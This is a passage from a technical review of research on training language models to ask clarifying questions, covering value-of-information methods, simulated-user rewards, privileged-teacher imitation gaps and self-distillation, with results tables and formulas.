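A current model can attempt the calculation without special training. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then simulates replies to several candidate questions, re-estimates the probabilities after each reply, and asks the best question if its value exceeds a set penalty for asking. The researchers tested this method on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty, even though the researchers had tuned some alternatives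 for each task.

One of those alternatives was to ask until the model's confidence passed a fixed threshold. This rule ignores the stakes, so it treats a wrong guess about an animal the same as a wrong diagnosis. But the value-of-information method relies on the model's own probabilities, so a model that is wrongly sure of Oregon will calculate that asking is pointless.

#### Giving the model the price of a question

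Some users mind being asked questions more than others, so a designer can state the penalty for a question in the prompt. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model whose prompt gives one penalty for each question and another for each word of its answer. The model can ask a question, give one answer, or answer several readings of the request. For example, a user who asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won may mean the men's or the women's team. If asking which team would raise expected accuracy by $\delta$ points, the model should ask when the penalty for the question is less than $\delta$. If covering both teams would bring the same gain, the model should cover both when the total penalty for the extra words is less than $\delta$.

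When the researchers only described the prices, strong models failed to take them into account, even with step-by-step reasoning. After training, the model adjusted its behavior to the prices, including ones it had not seen in training.

The training method also avoids rewarding lucky guesses. An assistant that answers for the men's team gets full reward whenever the simulated user meant the men's team. Berant and colleagues therefore averaged the reward for each course of action over all the readings of a question, and trained the model only on examples of the best course. Guessing the men's team then earns a lower average reward, because the average includes users who meant the women's team.

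### Why preference training discouraged questions

Chat models learn much of how they reply from preference training, in which people compare possible replies and the model learns to give more of the kind they prefer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggest in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this is why models rarely ask clarifying questions. Raters see the conversation so far and rank candidates for the next reply only. A question therefore looks less complete than a full answer that assumes one interpretation of the request, because the question's benefit comes one turn later.

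The remedy is to continue the conversation before judging the model's question. Several simulated users send the same request but expect different answers. Each one replies to the model's question, the model answers, and the training method ranks the question by how many users got the answer they expected. A direct answer wins any tie, so the model isn't rewarded for asking a question that helps nobody.

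Zhang, Knox and Choi tested this on short factual questions from Google searches, using three small models. For Llama 3, the score for matching the users' expected answers (F1, on a scale of 0 to 100) was as follows:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 24.8 |
| Always ask first, learned from examples | 31.5 |
| The same, then ranking questions with an ordinary preference model | 30.9 |
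| The same, then ranking questions by the later answers | 36.5 |

The ordinary preference model was trained on over 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, yet it didn't improve Llama 3's questions and improved Gemma's only slightly. It improved Llama 2's more, but still less than ranking by later answers did. So judgments of single replies are a poor guide to which question is best. The preference model ranked only questions here, so the experiment doesn't test whether raters generally prefer answers over questions. That part of the explanation is plausible but speculative.

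Some of the gain may also come from hints in the simulated user's replies. The simulated user had seen the expected answer, and although the researchers discarded replies that contained it, a reply can narrow down the answer without stating it. Asking a clarifying question raised Llama 3's score even on unambiguous questions, from 31.2 to 42.9, although those questions had only one reading.

Choosing when to ask proved much harder than asking. When a version of Llama 2 could either ask or answer, it asked 56% of the time. Its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous only slightly more often than random choices at the same rate did (53.7% versus 52.1%).

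### Hiding details and rewarding their recovery

Simulated users that have information the model lacks made this kind of training practical at large scale. The 2023 paper *CLAM* had already used them to evaluate models automatically. Pranav M R and colleagues use one to train a model, and their procedure is a good template because the designer knows exactly what is missing from each request.

They hide between 1 and 15 details of a long, human-written description of a photograph, favoring important ones, and give the assistant a short request based on the rest. The assistant asks the simulated user one question for each hidden detail, although it doesn't know how many there are. It then writes its best description of the image, and a judge model checks it with a yes-or-no question for each hidden detail, such as "Is the car red?"

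The reward is the share of hidden details that appear in the final description $y$:

$$r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \chi_i(y),$$

where $k$ is the number of hidden details and $\chi_i(y)$ is 1 if detail $i$ passes its check and 0 otherwise. The assistant gets no reward for a question as such. A vague question wastes a turn and lowers the share it can recover.

The reward counts correct guesses, but the training method largely cancels them out. The assistant makes 32 attempts at each request, and training favors the attempts that score above the group's average. If the request mentions a beach, nearly every attempt will include sand, so including it raises the average about as much as it raises each score. If only one attempt uncovers a detail by asking about it, that detail raises the attempt's score relative to the average.

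The team trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 290 descriptions and tested it on 78 others. When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% afterwards. When it could not ask questions, it recovered 14.8% before and 13.6% afterwards. Training therefore taught the model to ask better questions but did not improve its guessing. This is about the clearest evidence against the prediction that practice with missing information makes a model better at guessing, at least when the model can ask questions and the reward depends on the replies.

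#### What the questions cost

The trained models' questions were 22 to 37 words longer on average, and the replies were 7 to 10 words longer. The number of questions was fixed, but longer questions can collect more information per turn. When the researchers adjusted for the number of questions and the length of questions, replies and descriptions, the trained models' advantage was between 6 and 17 percentage points, much smaller than the unadjusted gains of about 38 to 58 points. The adjustment probably removes too much, because some of the longer replies result from better questions. Still, counting questions while ignoring their length creates an incentive for longer questions.

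The model also stopped asking questions too early when it could choose when to stop. With a patient simulated user, it asked on average 1.9 fewer questions than there were hidden details, and a version trained with impatient users asked 4.8 fewer. Across settings, giving the model this choice lowered recovery by 7 to 13 points. This is probably because the model always had a fixed number of questions in training, so it never practiced stopping.

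Training with impatient users, who might end the conversation at any point, didn't help, though in theory it should teach a model to ask its most valuable questions first. With impatient test users and a fixed number of questions, the model trained this way recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the model trained with patient users.

Every training request was also missing at least one detail, so the model had no opportunity to learn when it doesn't need to ask a question.

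#### A test with 76 people

Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the model with 76 people in a preregistered study. Each person saw a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered up to 15 questions from the model, stopping whenever they liked. They did this three times with the trained model and three times with the original. Both models asked a question every turn until the person stopped.

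| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the exchange | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Gain in similarity between the image and the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The gain in similarity is the improvement from the image made from the person's first request to the one made from the final description. With the trained model, people got closer matches while answering fewer questions and spending less time, although they read and wrote more. The trained model had no significant advantage in rounds with zero or one answer, which again suggests that the improvement came from the questions.

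The absolute gains in similarity are small, and the study didn't measure whether people found the images better. It also compared the model only with its untrained version, not with a stronger model. The participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they could answer almost any question about it, but a user who is still deciding what they want may not be able to answer the model's questions.

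### Separate rewards for when to ask and what to ask

A model that sometimes gets complete requests needs to learn when to ask as well as what to ask. Li and colleagues' method, CIGAsk, rewards each separately. Their main test uses questions about financial tables, and about 16% of the questions are ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, a user asks for the operating loss carryforward, but the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user rephrased the question, and the model gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then answered correctly.

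The reward for what to ask measures how much the user's reply helps. A frozen copy of the model, which does not change during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer $y^*$ with and without the reply:

$$\text{gain} = \log P(y^* \mid \text{with reply}) - \log P(y^* \mid \text{without reply}).$$

If the reply "as of December 31, 2019" raises that probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. CIGAsk multiplies the gain by 0.3, so the reward for the question is about 0.42. If the reply only repeats the request, the reward is about zero.

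A label marks each training question as ambiguous or clear, and the reward for when to ask depends on that label. If the question is ambiguous, the model gains 0.3 for asking about it and loses 0.3 for not asking. If the question is clear, the model loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing extra for answering directly.

Li and colleagues removed each reward in turn to see what it contributed, except the reward for the accuracy of the final answer, which they kept in all four versions.

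| Rewards besides accuracy | Answer score (0 to 1) | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| What to ask only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| When to ask only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The last row matters most to a designer who hopes that withholding information will be enough. The simulated user could supply what was missing, and accurate answers received more reward, yet the model asked for clarification on fewer than one in ten ambiguous questions. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model tries. This model was first trained on sample conversations that included clarifying questions, but it asked none when tested before reinforcement learning. Too few of its attempts during reinforcement learning would have included a clarifying question for the reward to strengthen the behavior.

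The full method overcorrects, making the model ask for clarification too often. If 16% of the test questions are ambiguous, a set of 1,000 has 160 ambiguous questions and 840 clear ones. At the rates in the first row, the model would ask for clarification on roughly 140 of the ambiguous questions and 218 of the clear ones, so about 60% of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. A larger penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions might lower that share. The right penalty depends on how common ambiguous requests are in actual use, which may differ from the training mix.

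The frozen copy was also essential. When the model in training judged its own questions instead, the answer score fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous questions, probably because the standard for a useful question shifted as the model changed.

#### Labels without human annotators

CIGAsk needs to know which training questions are ambiguous. A designer who removed the information already knows, but one who works with ordinary user requests does not. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, produce these labels automatically by giving each request to several language models and grouping their answers by meaning. If the answers fall into groups with shares $p_i$, the disagreement is

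$$E = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

This is 0 if all the models agree. If five models split three to two, it is about 0.67 with natural logarithms, which is above the method's suggested threshold of 0.45 for asking.

The models won't disagree if they all fill a gap in the request the same way. If all five interpret "Portland" as the city in Oregon, for example, the request looks clear. The method therefore has another model judge whether the request lacks something essential. If that judgment conflicts with the result from the five models, yet another model decides.

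### Showing the model when to ask

A designer who has the withheld information can also work out the ideal questions and train the model to imitate them. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, compared this approach with reinforcement learning in a simple shopping task. A customer refers to an item, such as "that jacket", and the assistant sees a list of items the customer could mean. The assistant can ask up to three questions about attributes such as brand, price or position before it names an item.

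A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and each question deducts 0.1. In the threshold formula, $L = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, so a model should ask whenever it is less than 95% sure and one question would identify the right answer. To produce the training examples, a program with access to the right item repeatedly chose the question that best narrowed the list.

| Assistant | Average reward |
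|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-7B | 0.486 |
| Same model, never allowed to ask | 0.584 |
| Trained to imitate the ideal questions | 0.938 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning that also scores each turn | 0.918 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning of the decision to ask or answer only | 0.940 |

The original model did worse than a model that never asked questions. It asked a question in 52% of the cases that needed none, and didn't ask one in 74% of the ambiguous cases. Most of its questions were offers to add an item to the cart or help with something else.

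Standard reinforcement learning, which rewards whole conversations, did not improve on imitation. In one of five runs, about three-quarters of the way through training, the model stopped asking second questions, and it ended with an average reward of 0.881. A reward for the whole conversation gives useful and redundant questions the same credit, so it is an imprecise way to teach a model when to stop. The most successful version did not change how the model wrote questions and trained only a small add-on that chose between asking and answering. More than 99% of the add-on's decisions followed a single rule, which was to ask while more than one item remained possible.

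Deciding whether to ask is usually harder than these scores suggest. A clear request came with a list of only one item, so the model could tell from the list's length whether to ask. The program that chose the ideal questions also needed a complete list of the items a user might mean, which real requests rarely come with.

### Asking what users can answer

Users reporting a software problem can leave out many things, and they may not know the answers to some of a programmer's questions. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which questions are both useful and answerable. They used 500 real problem reports from open-source programs that have tests to check whether a repair works. GPT-5 rewrote the reports to leave out certain kinds of information, such as error messages, the expected behavior or the steps that reproduce the problem. On 700 of the rewritten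 reports, a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

The team estimated how much each kind of information contributed to success. Error messages contributed most, followed by details of how to make the repair and then descriptions of the expected behavior, though the estimates were too uncertain to establish the exact order. A traceback, for example, can lead an agent straight to the fault by showing where the program crashed. The estimates suggest that some kinds of information help more than others, so a model shouldn't simply ask about whatever is missing most often.

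The researchers also compared questions whose answers were in the full report with those whose answers weren't. Answerable questions tended to ask for something specific the user could see or do, such as sharing an error message or running a command. "What is the middleware execution order?" is unanswerable because it concerns the inside of a program that the user may know only from the outside.

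They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, to write a set of questions before the coding agent starts work. Running the agent after every attempt would have taken too much computing, so the reward measured the questions themselves on four scales:

- **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions that the shortened report doesn't already answer.
- **Diversity:** the share of questions that aren't near copies of others or generic enough to fit any report.
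- **Answerability:** the share of questions that the full report answers.
- **Relevance:** the average importance of the information requested, using the team's earlier estimates.

A set of questions had to pass each stage before the next one counted. This prevents the easy trick of turning a stated fact into a question, such as asking for the exit code that the report has just given. The full report will always contain the answer to such a question.

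| Questions from | Problems solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI after learning from examples only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI and GPT-5 differed by only three of the 250 test problems, so CLARITI did as well while asking 41% fewer questions. It recovered about three-quarters of the performance lost to the missing information. It asked for error messages in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. On one report where GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, CLARITI asked none.

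The reward for answerability mattered most. Without it, the model asked almost as many questions but solved barely more problems than an agent that asked none. This matches the threshold formula, in which a question is worth less when the user is less likely to know the answer. Even the fully trained model scored only 0.373 for answerability, so more than 60% of its questions were redundant or got no useful answer. But the full report is only a stand-in for what a user knows, and a real user might be able to answer some of the questions that got no useful answer here.

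The importance estimates came from the same collection of 500 reports as the test problems, which may have helped CLARITI a little. The training reports came from different programs.

### Better questions and fewer confident mistakes

None of these measures shows whether a model detects that it is still missing information when it stops asking. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) examines this in a shopping task. A simulated user begins with a vague wish, such as "I need something to keep him busy", and becomes more specific as the assistant asks questions. The assistant decides when to stop asking. After every turn, it also ranks 15 similar products in a separate thread and rates its confidence in each.

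The team trained Qwen3.5-9B with a reward for ranking the right product highly, minus a small penalty for each turn. The team then grouped the outcomes by whether the model's first choice was right and whether its confidence was above or below the typical level.

| Outcome | Before training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 11.0% | 16.9% |
| Right but uncertain | 4.0% | 6.7% |
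| Wrong and confident | 53.0% | 18.8% |
| Wrong but uncertain | 32.0% | 57.5% |

After training, the model found the right product in 23.6% of cases, up from 15.2%, but its confidence changed more. Confident mistakes fell by almost two-thirds, although the reward depended on the ranking and the number of turns, not on confidence. The optimistic prediction about withheld information would lead us to expect this kind of side benefit. However, the model may not have become better at finding things out. On a scale from 0 to 1, its uncertainty fell by 0.15 over a conversation, compared with 0.29 before training, so it became more cautious partly by drawing weaker conclusions from what users told it.

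People are still better than the typical model at holding the conversation. Fifty people took the assistant's role in an easier version with more specific opening requests, and 48% of them identified the right product. The typical model managed about 25%. The best reached 36.9%, though its gap from the human figure could be chance. The researchers then gave the models the conversations that the people had held, and the typical model chose correctly 49.5% of the time. The models could draw the right conclusion from good answers but had not asked the questions that would produce them. That fits the image study, where training improved the questions but not the guesses.

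### Which studies tested a new domain

Most of these experiments tested the model on new examples of the task it was trained on. A few also changed the subject or the source of the requests.

| Study | Training | Furthest test without retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pranav M R and colleagues | Image requests, simulated users | Image requests, real users |
| Khebour and Krishnaswamy | Items in shopping scenes | New conversations from the same dataset |
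| Dai and colleagues | Shopping | New shopping tasks |
| Berant and colleagues | Factual or financial questions, separately | New prices for questions and words |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | Software problems | Software problems in other programs |
| Li and colleagues | Financial tables | General-knowledge questions |

Dai and colleagues also had coding and office tasks, but they leave open whether training on shopping would help with those. Li and colleagues say their method transfers to questions about passages of text and to general questions, but they trained a new model for each. Their results show that the method works on other data, but don't show whether a model that has learned to ask about tables will ask about anything else.

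*A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) offers more direct evidence. It describes a small model that learned from four collections of documents when to ask a user for clarification before answering. The model kept its advantage over models that had only instructions in two new subjects, banking and telecommunications. Several larger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, asked too often in those subjects. The paper concludes that the skill is general, but the test changed the subject more than the kind of task, because the model was still answering questions from documents. Banking was also not entirely new, since one of the training collections covered finance.

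The general-knowledge test of CIGAsk changed more, since the model no longer had a table to consult. The model kept its accuracy when it had to answer directly. When it could choose, it asked for clarification on 5.6% of the questions in one collection and 9.4% in the other, a set of real Google searches called NQ Open. Li and colleagues interpret these low rates as restraint, but the NQ Open result may mean that the model largely stopped asking when it had no table. Zhang, Knox and Choi report that human annotators found about 56% of NQ Open questions ambiguous, and the model had asked for clarification on about 87% of ambiguous questions on financial tables.

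## Learning from a teacher who sees the hidden information

A teacher that has the answer normally acts on it at once, so a student that copies the teacher gets no examples of how to find the answer. The program that taught Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping assistant was told which item the customer wanted, but it instead demonstrated the questions an assistant without that information should ask.

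### The imitation gap

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two doors. Opening the door that hides gold earns 10 points, and opening the one that hides a tiger loses 100. An agent can give up 1 point to listen first, which (in the simplest version) always reveals where the tiger is. An expert who already knows where the tiger is opens the right door and never listens. A student who watches many demonstrations sees the expert open each door about half the time, for no visible reason, and learns to pick a door at random. Picking at random loses 45 points on average, while listening first and then opening the right door would earn 9.

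Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call this difference between the teacher's behavior and the student's the imitation gap. They prove that a student who imitates as well as possible learns

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s) \,\big|\, o\big],$$

where $s$ is the full situation, $o$ is the part the student can see, and $a$ is an action. The student learns the teacher's behavior averaged over everything hidden from the student.

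Suppose that 70% of users who write "Portland" mean Oregon. An assistant can't see which city each user means, but it learns to imitate a teacher who can. It will book Oregon 70% of the time, regardless of which city the user means, so it will be right in $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of cases. This is worse than always booking Oregon, which would be right in 70% of cases. More examples won't help, because the assistant is already imitating the teacher as well as it can.

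Averaging blurs only the behavior that depends on the hidden information. The teacher books without asking a question whatever the hidden information is, so the student copies that habit and makes confident guesses.

A student that imitates a teacher who sees hidden information can perform badly even when the student could easily find that information itself. In Weihs and colleagues' lighthouse example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, and its goal is at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks there. The student sees only nearby squares, so it should walk to either end and turn around if the goal isn't there. But half of the demonstrations go left and half go right, so it learns to step left or right at random until it sees an end. With 10 squares on each side and a view of one square, the sensible plan takes 19 steps on average and the random walk takes 91.

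Reinforcement learning after imitation may not fix this problem. In another of their examples, the first of four doors gives 1 point to anyone who enters a fixed code. One of the other three gives 2 points and the other two take away 2, and only the teacher knows which is which. A student without that knowledge does best to learn the code by trial and error. But the teacher always opens the 2-point door, so a student that imitates it learns to open one of those three doors at random, losing two-thirds of a point on average. Because it no longer tries the first door, it has almost no chance of finding a long code during later reinforcement learning. Similarly, if a designer fine-tunes an assistant on an informed teacher's bookings before reinforcement learning, the assistant may ask clarifying questions too rarely for the later training to reinforce them.

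The remedy that Weihs and colleagues propose, called ADVISOR, is to imitate the teacher only where imitation can work. They train an auxiliary student purely to predict the teacher's actions from what a student can see. Where its predictions are good, the main student imitates. Where they are poor, the teacher must be using something hidden, and the main student learns from rewards instead:

$$\text{loss} = w(s)\cdot\text{imitation loss} + \big(1-w(s)\big)\cdot\text{reinforcement learning loss}.$$

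The weight $w(s)$ is near 1 in the first case and near 0 in the second. Across 13 tasks in grid worlds and simulators, this method did better than imitation alone, reinforcement learning alone, or the usual combinations of the two. Vuorio and colleagues instead use the demonstrations to infer the expert's goals. The designer adds an estimate of the penalty for exploring, and the agent then plans for its own uncertainty, much as in the epistemic POMDP.

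#### When hidden information does no harm

Some students can infer the information that only the teacher was given. *One Symptom, Three Levers* describes a self-driving experiment in which one agent learned to drive with the exact layout of the scene, and a second agent with only a camera learned to imitate it. This worked because the camera image contains the layout. The review concludes from such cases that giving the teacher extra information helps only if the student can reconstruct that information when it is used.

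Deliberative alignment passes this test, although its teacher also reads something that the student doesn't. The safety policy for a category of requests stays the same across requests, whereas each math problem has a different solution. The student can therefore memorize the policy and doesn't have to average over different possibilities.

### A language model as its own teacher

Self-distillation applies this kind of teaching to a language model without needing a stronger one. In the version that most recent studies examine, it works as follows:

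1. The model reads a problem and writes an attempt.
2. A copy of the model, acting as the teacher, reads the same problem together with extra information $c$, such as a correct solution. At each point in the attempt, it gives a probability to every possible next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

In the notation of Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, training minimizes

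$$\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y_{<t}$ is the attempt so far, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Reinforcement learning gives one score to a whole attempt. Here the student gets feedback on every token, which is the method's main attraction.

The averaging result still applies. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for a common form of the objective, the best possible student matches the teacher averaged over the solutions the teacher might have seen.

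*PAST* (2026) gives an extreme example of a teacher that performs a task perfectly but teaches the student nothing. The task is to write $T$ binary digits that are all the same, which only requires repeating the first digit. A student that writes random digits succeeds with probability $2^{1-T}$, or one time in 512 when $T$ is 10. The teacher is given the last digit of the student's own attempt and predicts it at every position. This teacher would always succeed if it wrote the digits itself. But nothing the student has written so far reveals the secret digit, so to the student, the teacher's prediction is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The student already gives each a probability of one half, so training changes nothing.

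*Look Before You LEAP* (2026) found that distillation also discouraged information-gathering in a real model that reads images. The student can use a tool to enlarge part of a picture, while the teacher receives the relevant part already cropped. Distillation made the student call the tool less, because the teacher did not need it. The paper says the student needs to learn when its view is insufficient, where to look, and what to answer after looking, but copying this teacher trains only the last of these.

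### What happens to expressed doubt

Kim and colleagues measured how seeing a solution changes a model's reasoning. They took 100 math problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open reasoning model, solved between one-eighth and one-half of the time. They then counted occurrences of ten words that often mark uncertainty in its reasoning, including "wait", "perhaps", "maybe" and "check".

| What the model sees besides the problem | Share correct | Length in tokens | Uncertainty words per answer | Per 1,000 tokens |
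|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| The solution without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer the model wrote earlier with the solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution with its reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

Most of the drop from 182.5 to 8.8 came from the answers becoming much shorter, but the words also became about two-thirds less frequent for a given length of text. This is reasonable for a model that has the solution, but it leaves open how a model that learns to write this way will work without one.

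Kim and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on 800 correct answers written with the full solution in view, and another copy on 800 correct answers written without it. They then tested both on competition problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| 800 answers written without the solution | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
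| 800 answers written with the solution | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

Every answer in both sets was correct, so a designer who checked only for errors would have seen no difference between them. But the guided answers were about one-sixth as long as the others, so the model may have got worse because it learned to stop early, regardless of the wording it learned.

Another experiment partly addresses this. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the researchers penalized the ten words wherever they appeared, even in correct answers. Responses again became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with self-distillation. This is evidence that losing the words can lower accuracy, but it doesn't separate expressing doubt from acting on it, because a model that can't write "wait" or "check" may also do less checking.

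The model writes these words in its working and may still not tell the user that something is missing. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models expressed doubts in their working but still gave definite final answers. The problems in this experiment were also all complete. The experiment shows that informed teachers can suppress doubt, but it doesn't show that their students would book the wrong Portland more often.

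#### Why chemistry was different

On a set of chemistry questions, the same kind of self-distillation shortened the answers and quickly improved the score. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference from the math results to how much the tasks vary. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test questions come from the same six. The math training set has 14,000 distinct problems, and the test problems come from other sources.

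They checked this by training another model, Qwen3-8B, on between 1 and 512 math problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation raised the training score quickly and made responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind ordinary reinforcement learning. On new competition problems, scores fell most after training on the fewest problems. A model apparently doesn't need to hesitate when it sees the same few tasks repeatedly, but hesitation becomes useful when the tasks change.

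### Whether the solution teaches anything

In October 2026, several studies tested whether students learn anything from the hidden solution at all. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a programming experiment in which self-distillation had beaten reinforcement learning. The original experiment trained and tested models on the same problems, holding back only some of the checks on each program. When the team kept half of the problems for testing, self-distillation lowered three models' scores on those problems by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, while reinforcement learning raised those scores by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points.

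They also trained Qwen3-8B on one subject at a time and tested it on all five.

| Trained on | Score there before training | After self-distillation | After reinforcement learning | Other four subjects, self-distillation | Other four subjects, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 30.5 | 52.5 | 51.0 | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | 41.3 | 77.7 | 68.9 | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | 59.0 | 73.5 | 76.2 | −7.1 | +1.2 |
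| Physics | 59.2 | 73.1 | 72.4 | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Using software tools | 57.9 | 53.5 | 66.3 | +0.9 | −2.1 |

*The last two columns give the average change in percentage points.*

The chemistry advantage is real, but it came with large losses outside chemistry. Kim and colleagues could not have seen these losses in their chemistry data, because the test questions were also about chemistry.

For math, Adhinarta and colleagues varied what the teacher saw. They used Qwen3 models, which have a thinking mode in which they reason at length before answering. In the standard recipe, the teacher sees the solution and has thinking mode on, while the student has it off. With thinking off, the 8-billion-parameter student averaged 19.3% on three math competitions before training. It reached 33.1% with a teacher that saw the right solution, 33.2% with one that saw the solution to a different problem, and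 44.6% with one that saw no solution. When the teacher's thinking mode was off too, the student stayed near 20% whatever the teacher saw, so the gains came from the student picking up the habit of reasoning at length.

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) shows that the teacher does use the solution. On 35 problems that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had never solved in 12 attempts, it succeeded 0% of the time without the solution and 59% with it. With the solution, it also recovered more often when asked to continue from someone else's mistake. But even with the solution in view, models of three sizes flagged only 13% to 25.5% of flawed partial answers. The student needs a teacher that recognizes where the student went wrong, and a model can use a solution to get the right answer without doing that.

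The most careful comparison suggests that giving the teacher hidden information may help. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) wrote six versions of this information for each of 5,319 problems, from the bare answer to the full reasoning. For a small Qwen model, a teacher without any of it produced much of the improvement. A polished solution added 1.3 points, but this gain was no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing six versions. For another small model, the full reasoning added 2 points halfway through training.

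Their results also complicate the explanation based on uncertainty words. They trained students on either short direct answers or long reasoning, with the same problems and solutions. Students trained on short answers improved and those trained on long reasoning got worse, even though the teacher discouraged words such as "wait" in both cases. Losing these words may be one cause of harm, as Kim and colleagues' penalty suggests, but it doesn't predict which students will get worse.

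### Showing the teacher less

If a teacher that sees the complete solution teaches poorly, a designer can withhold part of the solution from the teacher too, bringing its view closer to the student's. Weihs and colleagues had already found that, in a two-dimensional version of the lighthouse task, students learned most from teachers whose field of view was closest to their own.

*One Symptom, Three Levers*, which covers work up to August 2026, ranks kinds of information by how directly they give away the solution. The bare answer works worst. In one comparison with a stronger model as the teacher, students scored 59.5 on a set of exam questions when the teacher was given the answer, 63.0 when it was given nothing extra, and 71.3 when it was given step-by-step hints. In another, a critique that kept the student's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones beat the full solution by 5.27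 points. The critique leaves the student's sound reasoning unchanged, whereas a teacher given the full solution changes its predictions everywhere.

The later experiments weaken part of this ranking. The review counts error messages from running a program as helpful information, but it cites the programming result that Adhinarta and colleagues could not reproduce on new problems. The review recommends comparing every teacher with one given no extra information or random information, but few of the studies it covers did so.

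Liu, Delafrooz Noroozi and Madhow (2026), in *MASS*, hide random parts of the solution. They make several copies, each with different passages masked, and average the teacher's predictions across the copies:

$$\hat{p}_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_T\big(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}, \text{masked solution } k\big).$$

A prediction that depends on one passage gets less weight because some copies lack that passage. Guidance that remains despite the masking is more likely to be something the student could have worked out. The method also gets better at masking influential passages over time, and it ignores corrections on which the copies disagree too much.

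| Model | Before training | Teacher sees the full solution | Masked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.0 | 41.2 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 62.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.0 | 69.0 | 73.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 61.3 | 63.1 | 68.1 |

*Average accuracy on three math competitions, in percent.*

Students of the masked teacher also kept most of their uncertainty words, while students of the fully informed teacher used fewer and fewer. Masking is the most promising of the repairs, but Liu and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a teacher that sees no solution. The gain over the fully informed teacher might therefore come from the masking itself or from the teacher seeing less. Training and testing both used mathematics, so the result doesn't show whether masking reduces the losses in other subjects.

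### Hints after failure

A designer can also withhold the solution until the model has tried and failed, then reveal a little of it and let the model try again. This is closer to productive failure than any other training method here.

Engineers adopted this approach because reinforcement learning learns from differences in reward, and there are none when every attempt at a hard problem fails. A hint that makes one attempt succeed creates a difference. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) gives hints only when every unaided attempt has failed. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows the model the answers to such problems and has it write its own hints.

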